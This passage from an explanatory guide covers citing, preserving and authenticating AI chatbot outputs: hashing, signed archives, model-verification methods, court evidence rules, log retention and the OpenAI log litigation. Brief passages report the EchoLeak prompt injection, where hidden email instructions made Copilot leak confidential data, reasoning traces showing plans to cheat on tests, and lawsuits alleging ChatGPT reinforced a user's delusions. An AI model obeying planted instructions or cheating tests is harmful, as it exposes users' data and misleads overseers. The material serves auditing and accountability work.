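The main academic style guides recommended different citation forms in 2023. The American Psychological Association (APA) listed the company as the author, followed by the year and the tool's name and version, and suggested putting long answers in an appendix or online supplement. The Modern Language Association (MLA) named no author and used the prompt as the title. *The Chicago Manual of Style* put the tool, the company and the date in a note, and generally kept the output out of the bibliography because readers could not retrieve it. All three have since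 updated their advice, so writers should check the current guidance for the exact form.

Whichever style a writer uses, the citation can only point to a saved copy. It can't replace one.

### The Bluebook's screenshot rule

Rule 18.3 of *The Bluebook*, the citation manual that most American law reviews follow, requires authors who cite a language model to save a screenshot of the output as a PDF. The rule is new in the 22nd edition, published in May 2025. The citation gives the person who wrote the prompt, the model and its version, the exact prompt in quotation marks, the date, and where the PDF is stored. In one of the manual's examples, a user asks Google's Gemini whether Beyoncé or Taylor Swift would make a better Supreme Court justice, and the PDF is on file with the *Columbia Law Review*. Separate parts of the rule cover search results and other AI-generated content, such as images.

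The rule was poorly received. In September 2025, LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported that Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, had called it "bonkers". The manual's editors had not replied to LawNext's request for comment.

Some of the criticism is right. Gunder and Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, point out that another of the manual's examples breaks its own rule by not quoting the prompt. The part on images doesn't ask for a date. The part on search results gives an example with 6,050,000 hits but doesn't explain how many of them the author should save. A new edition could fix these drafting errors.

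It is also unclear when the rule applies. If it covered every use of AI in drafting, a lawyer might have to print prompts that contain a client's medical details or doubts about a witness. Gunder argues that this would violate the duty of confidentiality and expose protected legal work. The risk is realistic, because Florida's appellate courts require citations to follow the latest edition and some judges elsewhere already order lawyers to disclose their use of AI. But the objection has little force against a rule limited to outputs that an author quotes as evidence.

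The complaint about the burden on lawyers is weaker. Gunder cites a study in which fewer than 5 percent of lawyers and their staff could make a PDF with working links and bookmarks, but Rule 18.3 requires neither. In the same study, more than 85 percent could make an ordinary PDF. Woods argues more convincingly that a long chat doesn't fit on one screen and that many lawyers don't know how to capture the rest.

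The requirement to quote the exact prompt also works poorly for long chats. A lawyer may upload several documents, revise a draft five times and finish with a request to capitalize the word "Court". That last prompt doesn't show how the draft was produced, and the whole series is too long for a footnote. The citation should therefore include a short description of the exchange, with the full text kept in the saved record.

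Gunder also doubts that a citation can help readers find the source, because they would get a different answer if they repeated the prompt. For outputs cited as evidence, this is the best argument for the rule, because readers have nothing to check without a stored copy.

Tanner urges lawyers to ignore Rule 18.3 and, in 99 percent of cases, to cite the sources that AI helped them find rather than the AI. For the remaining cases, Tanner's model citation still keeps the rule's central requirement by stating that the conversation is on file with the author. It also adds the words "not cited for accuracy of content", a useful phrase that the official rule lacks.

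Woods's own article also shows why copies are needed. Woods published it on a blog in July 2025, and LawNext noted that it no longer seemed to be accessible after TypePad, which hosted the blog, shut down. Gunder's 2026 review gives a Perma.cc copy next to the article's address, so readers have a second place to look.

The rule is right to require a copy, but a screenshot alone is a poor choice. It shows how the answer looked but often leaves out the model version, the earlier turns and the settings. Readers also have to request a copy that is "on file with" a journal. A text file of the whole conversation, kept with the PDF and deposited publicly where privacy allows, would serve readers better.

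### The journalist's record and citation

Suppose the journalist asked the question in a new chat on a personal account, and saved everything the same afternoon. A complete output record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | DEP-001 |
| Question | "How long does a landlord have to return a tenant's deposit?" |
| Answer | "The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit." (complete) |
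| Earlier turns | None |
| Attempts | One; no answer regenerated or discarded |
| Product and account | ChatGPT website, personal paid account |
| Model | GPT-5.3 Instant, as shown in the menu |
| Date and time | March 12, 2026, 2:07 p.m. Eastern time (18:07 UTC) |
| Memory and custom instructions | Off; none |
| Web search and files | Not used; none |
| Unknown | System prompt, routing, temperature |
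| Saved copies | Text file, PDF and account export, with a hash of each |
| Public copies | Share link; text and PDF in a repository under a DOI |
| Changes before publication | None |
| Fact checked against | The state's deposit statute, read on March 12, 2026: 21 days |

The "Unknown" row shows that the journalist looked for those details and couldn't get them. Without it, an auditor might wonder whether the journalist forgot to record them.

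The exact wording of the question matters too. The question names no state, so a reader may fairly criticize the article on the grounds that ChatGPT could not have known which law applied. A paraphrase such as "we asked about our state's deposit rules" would have hidden the omission.

The note in the article can be much shorter than the record:

> OpenAI, ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant), answer to "How long does a landlord have to return a tenant's deposit?", March 12, 2026, record DEP-001, [DOI]. The question was asked once, in a new chat with memory and web search off. This citation is evidence of the answer, not of the law.

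Under Rule 18.3, a law review would print something closer to this:

> Jane Doe, OpenAI GPT-5.3 Instant, "How long does a landlord have to return a tenant's deposit?" (Mar. 12, 2026) (on file with the newspaper).

The second version identifies the answer well enough, but readers can't tell from it that the journalist asked only once, or where to find a copy without writing to the newspaper. With either version, the article still needs to cite the statute for the 21-day limit.

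## Proving that a record has not been altered

The journalist sends record DEP-001 to the skeptical reader, who is not convinced. Anyone can use the developer tools built into most browsers to change "14 days" to "30 days" on a ChatGPT page in a few seconds, and a screenshot of the page will show no sign of the edit. A text file is even easier to edit.

Even an honest record can be called a fake by someone it embarrasses. In April 2018, the television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with old posts on her blog, or with the Internet Archive's captures of them. The Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues point out that the Archive's case would have been stronger if an independent service could have confirmed that the captures had not changed.

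### Hashes, timestamps and trees

The simplest protection is a hash, a short number computed from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 32-byte hash whatever the size of the file. Changing "30" to "14" in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If the journalist emails the hash to an editor on March 12, the editor can recompute it from the file in June to confirm that the file hasn't changed. The journalist should never resave the original, because even that can change the hash. A hash doesn't show when it was computed, so a journalist who kept the only copy of the hash could edit the file and compute a new one.

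An independent timestamp service solves that problem. The journalist sends it the hash, and the service adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The service never receives the conversation, which matters if it contains a tenant's personal details. The common standard for this is RFC 3161. OpenTimestamps, an alternative, anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, so checkers don't have to trust one company's clock and keys. Anchoring usually takes a few hours, according to PageCrawl, a company that archives web pages.

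A timestamp from March 12 proves that the file existed by then, so the journalist can't have invented the quotation after the reader complained. But the journalist could have typed a fake quotation at 2:07 p.m. and had the file timestamped at 2:10.

Linking the records in a large log is simpler than timestamping each one. In a hash chain, every record includes the hash of the one before it. Changing record 57 therefore changes the hash of every later record, so one timestamp on the last hash covers the whole log. But checking record 57 also requires all the records after it.

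A hash tree avoids this. The program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The newspaper has the root stamped. Suppose the log has eight records and an auditor wants to check record 3. The newspaper supplies record 3 and three hashes: one for record 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for the group 5–8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and should arrive at the stamped root.

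The proof that a record belongs to the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so the proof for a log of a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't need to see the other 999,999 records. The proof does reveal the hash of one neighboring record, and if that record is short and predictable, the auditor could find out its text by hashing guesses. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

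The tree proves that a record was in the log when the service stamped the root, but not that the log is complete. If the newspaper asked 300 questions and logged only the 200 worst answers, every proof would still be valid. The newspaper can make such cheating harder by having the list of questions stamped before it sends the first one, because an auditor can then demand an answer to every question on the list. But the newspaper could still run the whole list five times and log only the run it liked best.

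### Signed captures

Unlike these tools, a digital signature identifies who made the record. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

*WACZ Signing and Verification*, by Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, describes how to prove that a record has not been altered if it is stored in WACZ, a format that packs captured web pages into one file. The package includes a list of the hashes of its contents. The signer signs the hash of that list with a key tied to a web domain, and a timestamp service then stamps the signature. A checker recomputes the hashes, verifies both signatures, and confirms that the stated creation time is within 10 minutes of the timestamp. Some browser extensions use an anonymous version that contains only a public key, so a checker has to find out from another source whose key it is. The Harvard Library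 Innovation Lab offers a small code library for signing and stamping hashes in this way.

News organizations have tried signed captures. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) describes an Associated Press article that includes a signed capture of a tweet. If the author deletes the tweet, readers can still verify that Starling Lab, a research group, captured it at the stated time.

Kreymer and colleagues acknowledge that anyone checking a web capture has to trust whoever made it, because an ordinary secure web connection gives a browser no way to prove to outsiders what the server sent. The browser and the server share the same session keys, so a dishonest browser could make up the server's half of the recording. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* is therefore too strong in promising an "unbreakable digital chain of custody".

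It therefore matters who signs, because the newspaper's own signature does little to convince a reader who thinks the newspaper is lying. It would be better for the journalist to create a share link and ask a library or an outside lab to capture the page and sign the capture. OpenAI serves that page, so the journalist can't edit the answer on it. But the journalist could still have dictated the answer through custom instructions that the page may not show.

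### Archives that display altered pages

Web archives have shown how much the integrity of a copy depends on its custodian. *Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that outsiders could change what the Wayback Machine displayed without breaking into it. A 2011 capture of Reuters' home page tried to load a script from projecthaile.com, a domain that nobody owned anymore. The researchers bought the domain and put their own script there. Everyone who opened the capture saw a different headline and picture until the researchers turned the attack off.

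The attack worked because the Wayback Machine rewrites the addresses in a page to point to its own copies, but missed addresses that a script assembled as it ran. In a dissertation chapter on the same work, Lerner describes a more lasting attack on files that the archive never captured. The owner of the file's domain publishes a false version today and asks the archive to save it. No later copy can be closer in date to the old page, so the false version permanently becomes part of it.

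The Wayback Machine responded by instructing browsers not to load live content into captures. But in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested eight archives, including Perma.cc, and found at least one weakness in each. Some site owners could recognize an archive's crawler and give it a different page from the one the public saw. Others could prepare a page in advance so that they could later change what its capture showed.

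The operator of an archive can also alter its records. To demonstrate this, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) built an archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback". Its capture of a NASA page showed a carbon dioxide level of 406.31 parts per million in August 2017 and 270.31 in October.

*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), published in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, covers a case of suspected tampering with archived pages. In January 2026, archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive, began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. On February 7, Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion about what to do with the site, which Wikipedia cited almost 700,000 times. On February 18, evidence emerged that the site's operator had edited some saved pages, replacing an alias of their own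 with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later, the editors decided to remove the links and eventually block new ones.

One deliberate edit is enough to cause serious doubt about a source of evidence, because readers can't tell which other captures the operator has changed. One editor objected that only one case was known and that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the report of tampering. The objection that some pages survive only on archive.today is harder to answer. Editors discussed copying those captures to Wikipedia's own platform and removing the scripts, but the copies would preserve any false text already in them.

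Comparing hashes of the displayed pages would not have shown whether they had been altered, because a changed hash is almost no evidence of tampering. In the 442-day experiment described earlier, Aturban and colleagues included 1,396 captures from archive.today, under its archive.is address. Only 17 produced the same hash every time, partly because the archive kept switching between its own domain names in the links. Perma.cc's pages changed because a security service disguised any email addresses in them. Across all 17 archives in the study, 16 percent of captures gave a different hash on every one of 39 visits.

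An archive's own hashes do little to prove that its captures are unaltered. Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019), in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*, note that where an archive publishes hashes at all, they come from the same archive as the pages. An operator who edits a capture could therefore replace its hash too. A copy in a second archive can reveal a discrepancy, but not which version is right.

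In practice, the newspaper should hash the files it holds, such as the text file and the WACZ package, rather than a page that an archive reassembles for each visitor. It should then have those hashes timestamped on the day of capture.

### Proving which model wrote the text

Even a perfect capture of a share page shows only what OpenAI's website displayed. The most direct proof of where an answer came from would be the provider's own signature. If OpenAI signed each answer together with the question, the model name and the time, the journalist couldn't forge a signed answer, and OpenAI couldn't deny having signed it. A typical signature takes up only 64 bytes and a tiny fraction of a second to make, but as of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to offer signed answers that outsiders can check. Even with a signed model name, readers would have to trust the provider about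 which model it ran.

Attested hardware could supply better evidence. Some server chips hold a secret key from the manufacturer. The chip hashes the software that the server loads, that software can hash the model's weights, and the chip signs the hashes. A customer can then compare them with published ones. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, but the provider usually has physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which let someone with such access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract the secret keys from fully updated servers.

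If the weights are available, a checker can test the text against them. The strictest method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the weights, that the provider did the calculation correctly. It is far too slow for ordinary use. One system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens, at one step per token, would take more than 18 days.

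*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into 258 bytes, which adds up to about 16 kilobytes for a 2,000-token answer. The checker runs the finished text through the same model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences.

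In the tests, this method raised no false alarms and detected every substitution of another model. It also detected changes to the prompt, including a short hidden instruction to praise tacos. Slight further training and small changes to a prompt are harder to detect.

But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forger who has the weights can write any text, run it through the model and compute perfect fingerprints for it, so a match proves only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

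Token-DiFR also checks the choice of words. The provider and the checker must use the same seed, so their total scores for each candidate token should agree apart from rounding. Suppose the checker's totals are 2.10 for " 30", 2.08 for " 14" and 0.40 for " 21". The model should have chosen " 30", which has the highest total. If the answer contains " 14" instead, the gap is only 0.02, which rounding could explain, but a gap of 1.70 for " 21" is suspicious. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens.

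When both sides ran the model correctly, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. The trouble is that a provider with a minor fault, or one that has slightly compressed its model, often matches on more than 95 percent. The check therefore needs a lot of text:

| Method | What the checker needs | Extra work for the provider | Text needed to detect weights compressed to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
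| Token-DiFR | Weights and seed | None | About 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR, which uses fingerprints | Weights and fingerprints | Computing and sending fingerprints | About 2 tokens |

These figures are for an AUC above 0.999 in the best cases. Token-DiFR needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect smaller changes, such as compression of the model's working memory. On one model, when the honest baseline mixed different types of GPU, the standard version of Token-DiFR could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. The journalist's one-sentence answer is much too short to reveal compression, though a swapped number might show up as one large gap.

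A dishonest journalist can also cheat by choosing the seed. If one seed in ten leads the model to answer "21 days", the journalist can try seeds until that answer appears and then present a record that passes every check. Preventing this would require the journalist to fix the seed before asking, for example by including it in the stamped list of questions.

Anyone can already use Token-DiFR at temperature 0 to check a company that serves an open-weight model, because greedy decoding needs no seed. But a dishonest company could run the model faithfully at that setting and cheat at others. Outsiders can't use either method on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because they don't have the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could use both methods to check their own services.

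### What courts accept

American courts require much less than cryptographic proof. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims. A screenshot can meet this standard if the person who took it testifies about how they made it. The other side can still argue that it is fake, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

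Courts often rely on testimony from archive staff to authenticate web captures. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted Wayback Machine captures after the Internet Archive's office manager explained how the archive works and compared the exhibits with its records. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court held that a judge should not have treated a capture as beyond dispute without such authentication. This authentication would not necessarily uncover an attack like the one on the Reuters page, where the archive's stored records were intact and only the display was false.

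Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have allowed a written certification to replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, so the newspaper's engineer could certify that its program accurately logs each request and response. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. In practice, the certifying expert usually confirms that the hashes of the copy and the original match. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification.

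Both rules deal only with authenticity, so a certified copy may still be of a fabricated file, and a certified log may leave out inconvenient answers. The mathematics may also need explaining. *Web Archives As Evidence* (2018) quotes researchers who thought that courts might one day accept cryptographic evidence much as they accept DNA, but only after a serious effort to explain it to the public.

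Proposed Rule 707 concerns reliability instead. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the court would have to apply the same reliability test as for a human expert whenever the evidence would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 16, 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual rulemaking calendar it could not take effect before December 1, 2027.

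The rule could apply to a party who offers a model's analysis of what caused a car crash. It probably would not apply to a tenant who offers ChatGPT's answer only to show why they waited 30 days, since the tenant is not asking the court to believe the answer was right.

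## Deciding what to log, how long to keep it and who may see it

A court can consider a record only if someone kept it. Suppose the newspaper opens a housing assistant to the public. The assistant runs on a hosted model, looks up legal deadlines in a database and can email reminders to tenants. If one of its answers harms a tenant, investigators will ask the newspaper for the record, so it has to decide beforehand what to store.

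### What each field shows an investigator

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups, using a framework borrowed from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. System factors are present before the conversation starts, such as poor training data, a badly written system prompt or a bug in the scaffold. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the inputs, such as overlooking an error message. The researchers use that last term without assuming that a model has a human-like mind.

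They then list the information that can reveal each kind of cause:

| Category | Information | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | System prompt | Instructions that encouraged the behavior |
| | User's text | An unclear or conflicting request |
| | Web pages, emails and other outside text | False information or hidden instructions |
| | Inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffold | A filter that failed, or text lost on its way to the model |
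| | Reasoning trace, answers and actions | Causes of all three kinds |
| | Times and identifiers | The order of events, and which records belong together |
| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs | A recent update that introduced the fault |
| | Scaffold code and similar material | A fault in the design |
| | Version, temperature and seed | Mainly useful for reconstruction |
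| | Access to the same model and system | Mainly useful for reconstruction |
| Tool information | Name, version, instructions and permissions | A tool that was unsuitable or had too much access |
| | State, errors and stored user data | An outage, or results tailored to one user |

The two reconstruction rows let an investigator rerun the system under the same conditions. A temperature of 0.7 seldom explains a wrong answer, but a rerun at another temperature tests a different setup. The version also lets investigators group incidents that involve the same system.

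Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working toward an answer, need more caution. A trace can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat on a test, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. An investigator should treat it as a lead to check against the model's actions.

Without these records, people can learn little about failures like EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened, but outsiders still can't tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request or distinguished them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the email, the intermediate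 prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for Microsoft's defenses to find out.

### A log entry for one tool call

On December 1, 2026, a tenant asks the housing assistant when the deposit is due back. The assistant calls the deadline database and answers "30 days", although the law in the tenant's state allows 21. The entry for that step might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
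| Run and step | Run 4821, step 3 of 5 |
| Start and duration | 15:04:09.120 UTC; 0.34 seconds |
| User and session | Random codes; the tenant's name is in a separate file |
| Model | Full snapshot name, as requested and as returned |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; no seed |
| System prompt and scaffold | Prompt version 14; scaffold version 3.2; a hash of each |
| Input to the model | Link to the stored text, with a hash |
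| Tool | Deadline lookup 2.3; data last updated January 2024 |
| Request to the tool | The tenant's state; "return of deposit" |
| Result | "30 days"; no error |
| Permission | Read-only; name of the access key, but not the key itself |
| Effect | Nothing changed in the database |
| Output after the call | "The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit." |
| Filter | Passed |

The error came from the tool, whose data was almost three years old. With only the question and the answer, the newspaper would probably have blamed the model and might have paid for a better one, which would have repeated the figure. If the tool's result had been "21 days", the error would have occurred between the result and the answer. If the request to the tool had named the wrong state, the newspaper would have looked at how the assistant handled the tenant's question.

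The newspaper can also use the entry to work out whom else to warn, by searching for every run that used version 2.3 of the tool for the same state.

### How much space the log takes

Logs can grow faster than the conversations they describe, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. Suppose the system prompt takes 16 kilobytes, a conversation has ten model calls, and each call adds 4 kilobytes of new text. Saving everything sent and received at every call takes 10 × 16 + 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 380 kilobytes. Details such as times and settings add about 10 kilobytes.

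The newspaper could instead save each new piece of text once and store the system prompt once per version. A conversation would then take 40 + 10 = 50 kilobytes. For 10,000 conversations a day, at an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, the totals are:

| What the newspaper saves | Per day | After six months | Monthly cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full input at every call | 3.9 GB | 714 GB | $18 |
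| Each piece of text once | 0.5 GB | 92 GB | $2 |
| Each piece once, plus a 500-kilobyte screenshot per call | 50.5 GB | 9.2 TB | $231 |

Ezell and colleagues mention storage cost as a reason to limit retention, but it is a weak reason when the log is text. The newspaper will spend far more on staff time to secure the log, search it and answer requests for it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

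The EU's AI Act will require logs from "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It lists none for hiring tools, so a framework like that of Ezell and colleagues remains useful even where the law applies.

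*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use a system in their work. Both minimums apply unless other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

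None of these duties applies yet. Shortly before they were due to start on August 2, 2026, the European Union postponed them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. If one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before its deadline, the provider can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules until its design changes significantly. A provider relying on this exemption will need good change logs to show that the design has not changed significantly.

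In the United States, the main state laws on AI incidents cover developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports.

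Neither law applies to the newspaper, and its housing assistant would probably not count as high-risk in Europe. The newspaper could have record-keeping duties if it used AI to hire staff, because since October 2025 California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

Meeting a retention rule also takes more than a written policy. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Every few months, the newspaper can check this by asking someone outside the engineering team to find a randomly chosen conversation.

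### The case against keeping everything

A tenant who asks about a deposit may also mention an illness, a divorce or an immigration problem. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, argue that people may disclose more in a chat than in a form or a search query, because the exchange draws out context. They examined the privacy policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents, making it hard for a user to find out what happened to a conversation.

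California's privacy law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also give many users the right to have a company erase their personal data, with exceptions. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and a possible future need is a weak justification for keeping it.

A stored conversation can also leak. The share links that ended up in search engines exposed only chats that users had chosen to share, but a thief who copied the assistant's whole log would have every tenant's conversation. Replacing names with random codes gives limited protection, because a tenant may have typed an address into the chat. And the other side in a lawsuit can demand a log once it exists, even if most of the people in it have nothing to do with the dispute.

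The newspaper can delete a record and still prove that the others are unaltered. If it added a random number to each record before hashing it, it can erase the text and the number and keep only the hash, and the hash tree will still work for every other record.

### How long providers keep conversations

A deployer's own log may not be the only copy. The main providers' published periods at the end of 2025 were roughly these:

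| | Chat product | API | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days by default | For approved API customers |
| Anthropic | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | 30 days by default | For approved API customers |
| Google | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that staff reviewed | 55 days for abuse monitoring | On Google Cloud, with the right settings |

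Exceptions to a retention policy can matter more than its defaults. In May 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and longer where the law required it. The newspaper should keep a dated copy of the retention policy with its contract.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store inputs and outputs by default. This protects customers from a leak at the provider, but the provider may also have nothing to give an investigator. A newspaper that signs such a contract and keeps no log of its own will be unable to check a complaint.

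### The New York Times case against OpenAI

The largest dispute over stored conversations began as a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They accuse OpenAI of copying their articles to train its models and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The best evidence of reproduction would be ChatGPT's answers to ordinary users, which OpenAI had stored but was also deleting.

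On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, but OpenAI said it did not affect Enterprise and Edu accounts or API customers with zero-retention contracts. Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June despite OpenAI's privacy objections. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, by agreement between the parties, but it still had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

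The parties then argued about how many conversations the publishers could see. In May 2025 the Times had demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. When it was time to hand over the sample, OpenAI proposed to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

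Judge Wang rejected that proposal on November 7, 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, partly because conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defense. An auditor who finds 500 copied passages likewise can't tell how common copying is without knowing how many conversations had none.

OpenAI (2025) appealed to Judge Stein, arguing that disclosing so many private conversations was disproportionate to the needs of the case and that Judge Wang had given users' privacy too little weight. Judge Wang had relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026). On January 5, 2026, Judge Stein upheld her decision, finding it "neither clearly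 erroneous nor contrary to law" (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI complied, and says it used access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes a March court order to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. The order also required the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details from the logs. Judge Wang found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee who testified on its behalf, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

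That employee testified again in April. On July 9 the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis, asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, kept deleting after the May 2025 order, replaced millions of the logs the plaintiffs had requested for the sample, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were unusable. They also allege that OpenAI hid its ability to search the logs. In May 2025 the employee had declared that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content and would have to build one. The plaintiffs argue that the April testimony contradicts this, but the key passages are blacked out in the public version of their filing.

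These are one side's accusations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI has accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's internal use of OpenAI's models. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their work, and to tell the jury so. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that at the start of November 2026 they were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle some questions without a trial.

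The claim about replaced logs matters because the sample was meant to represent the whole. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples. If someone replaced conversations for reasons related to their content, the count could be far too low, and nobody could correct it without knowing which conversations were missing. A deployer that shares a sample should therefore record how it chose the conversations and list every replacement with the reason.

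The case also shows how much litigation a late decision about logging can cause. The publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings on access to the evidence. If the newspaper stores its log in searchable form and writes down its deletion rules before any dispute, it can answer a similar demand by running a narrow search and explaining truthfully what it has deleted.

### Conversations as evidence about officials and companies

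Chat logs can show how officials use AI. In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts to appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. The release established that a minister's chats with an AI product can be official records.

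The department released only what Kyle had asked in an official capacity. Official conversations are easier to identify if officials use separate accounts for work. A public body must also be able to export the conversations to comply with a request. Some requests produce far more material. In 2025, reporters at Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from city officials in Everett and Bellingham, Washington.

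In lawsuits over harm to users, it matters a great deal who has a copy of the conversation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they could quote them at length when they sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that the family had quoted selectively, gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Because both sides had the text, they could argue about what it meant and what OpenAI should have done.

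The estate of Suzanne Adams was in a weaker position. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The estate had excerpts of his chats only because he had posted videos of some of them online, and it alleged that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. The remaining conversations might help either side, but only OpenAI could read them then.

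Privacy is a concern here too, since Soelberg never agreed to let anyone read his chats. But a company being sued should not be the only one to decide which chats matter. A court can order the company to preserve everything and let both sides' lawyers read it under a confidentiality order. The newspaper can reduce the problem by letting tenants download their own conversations and by stating in advance who may request them after a death.

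### Short retention, holds and restricted access

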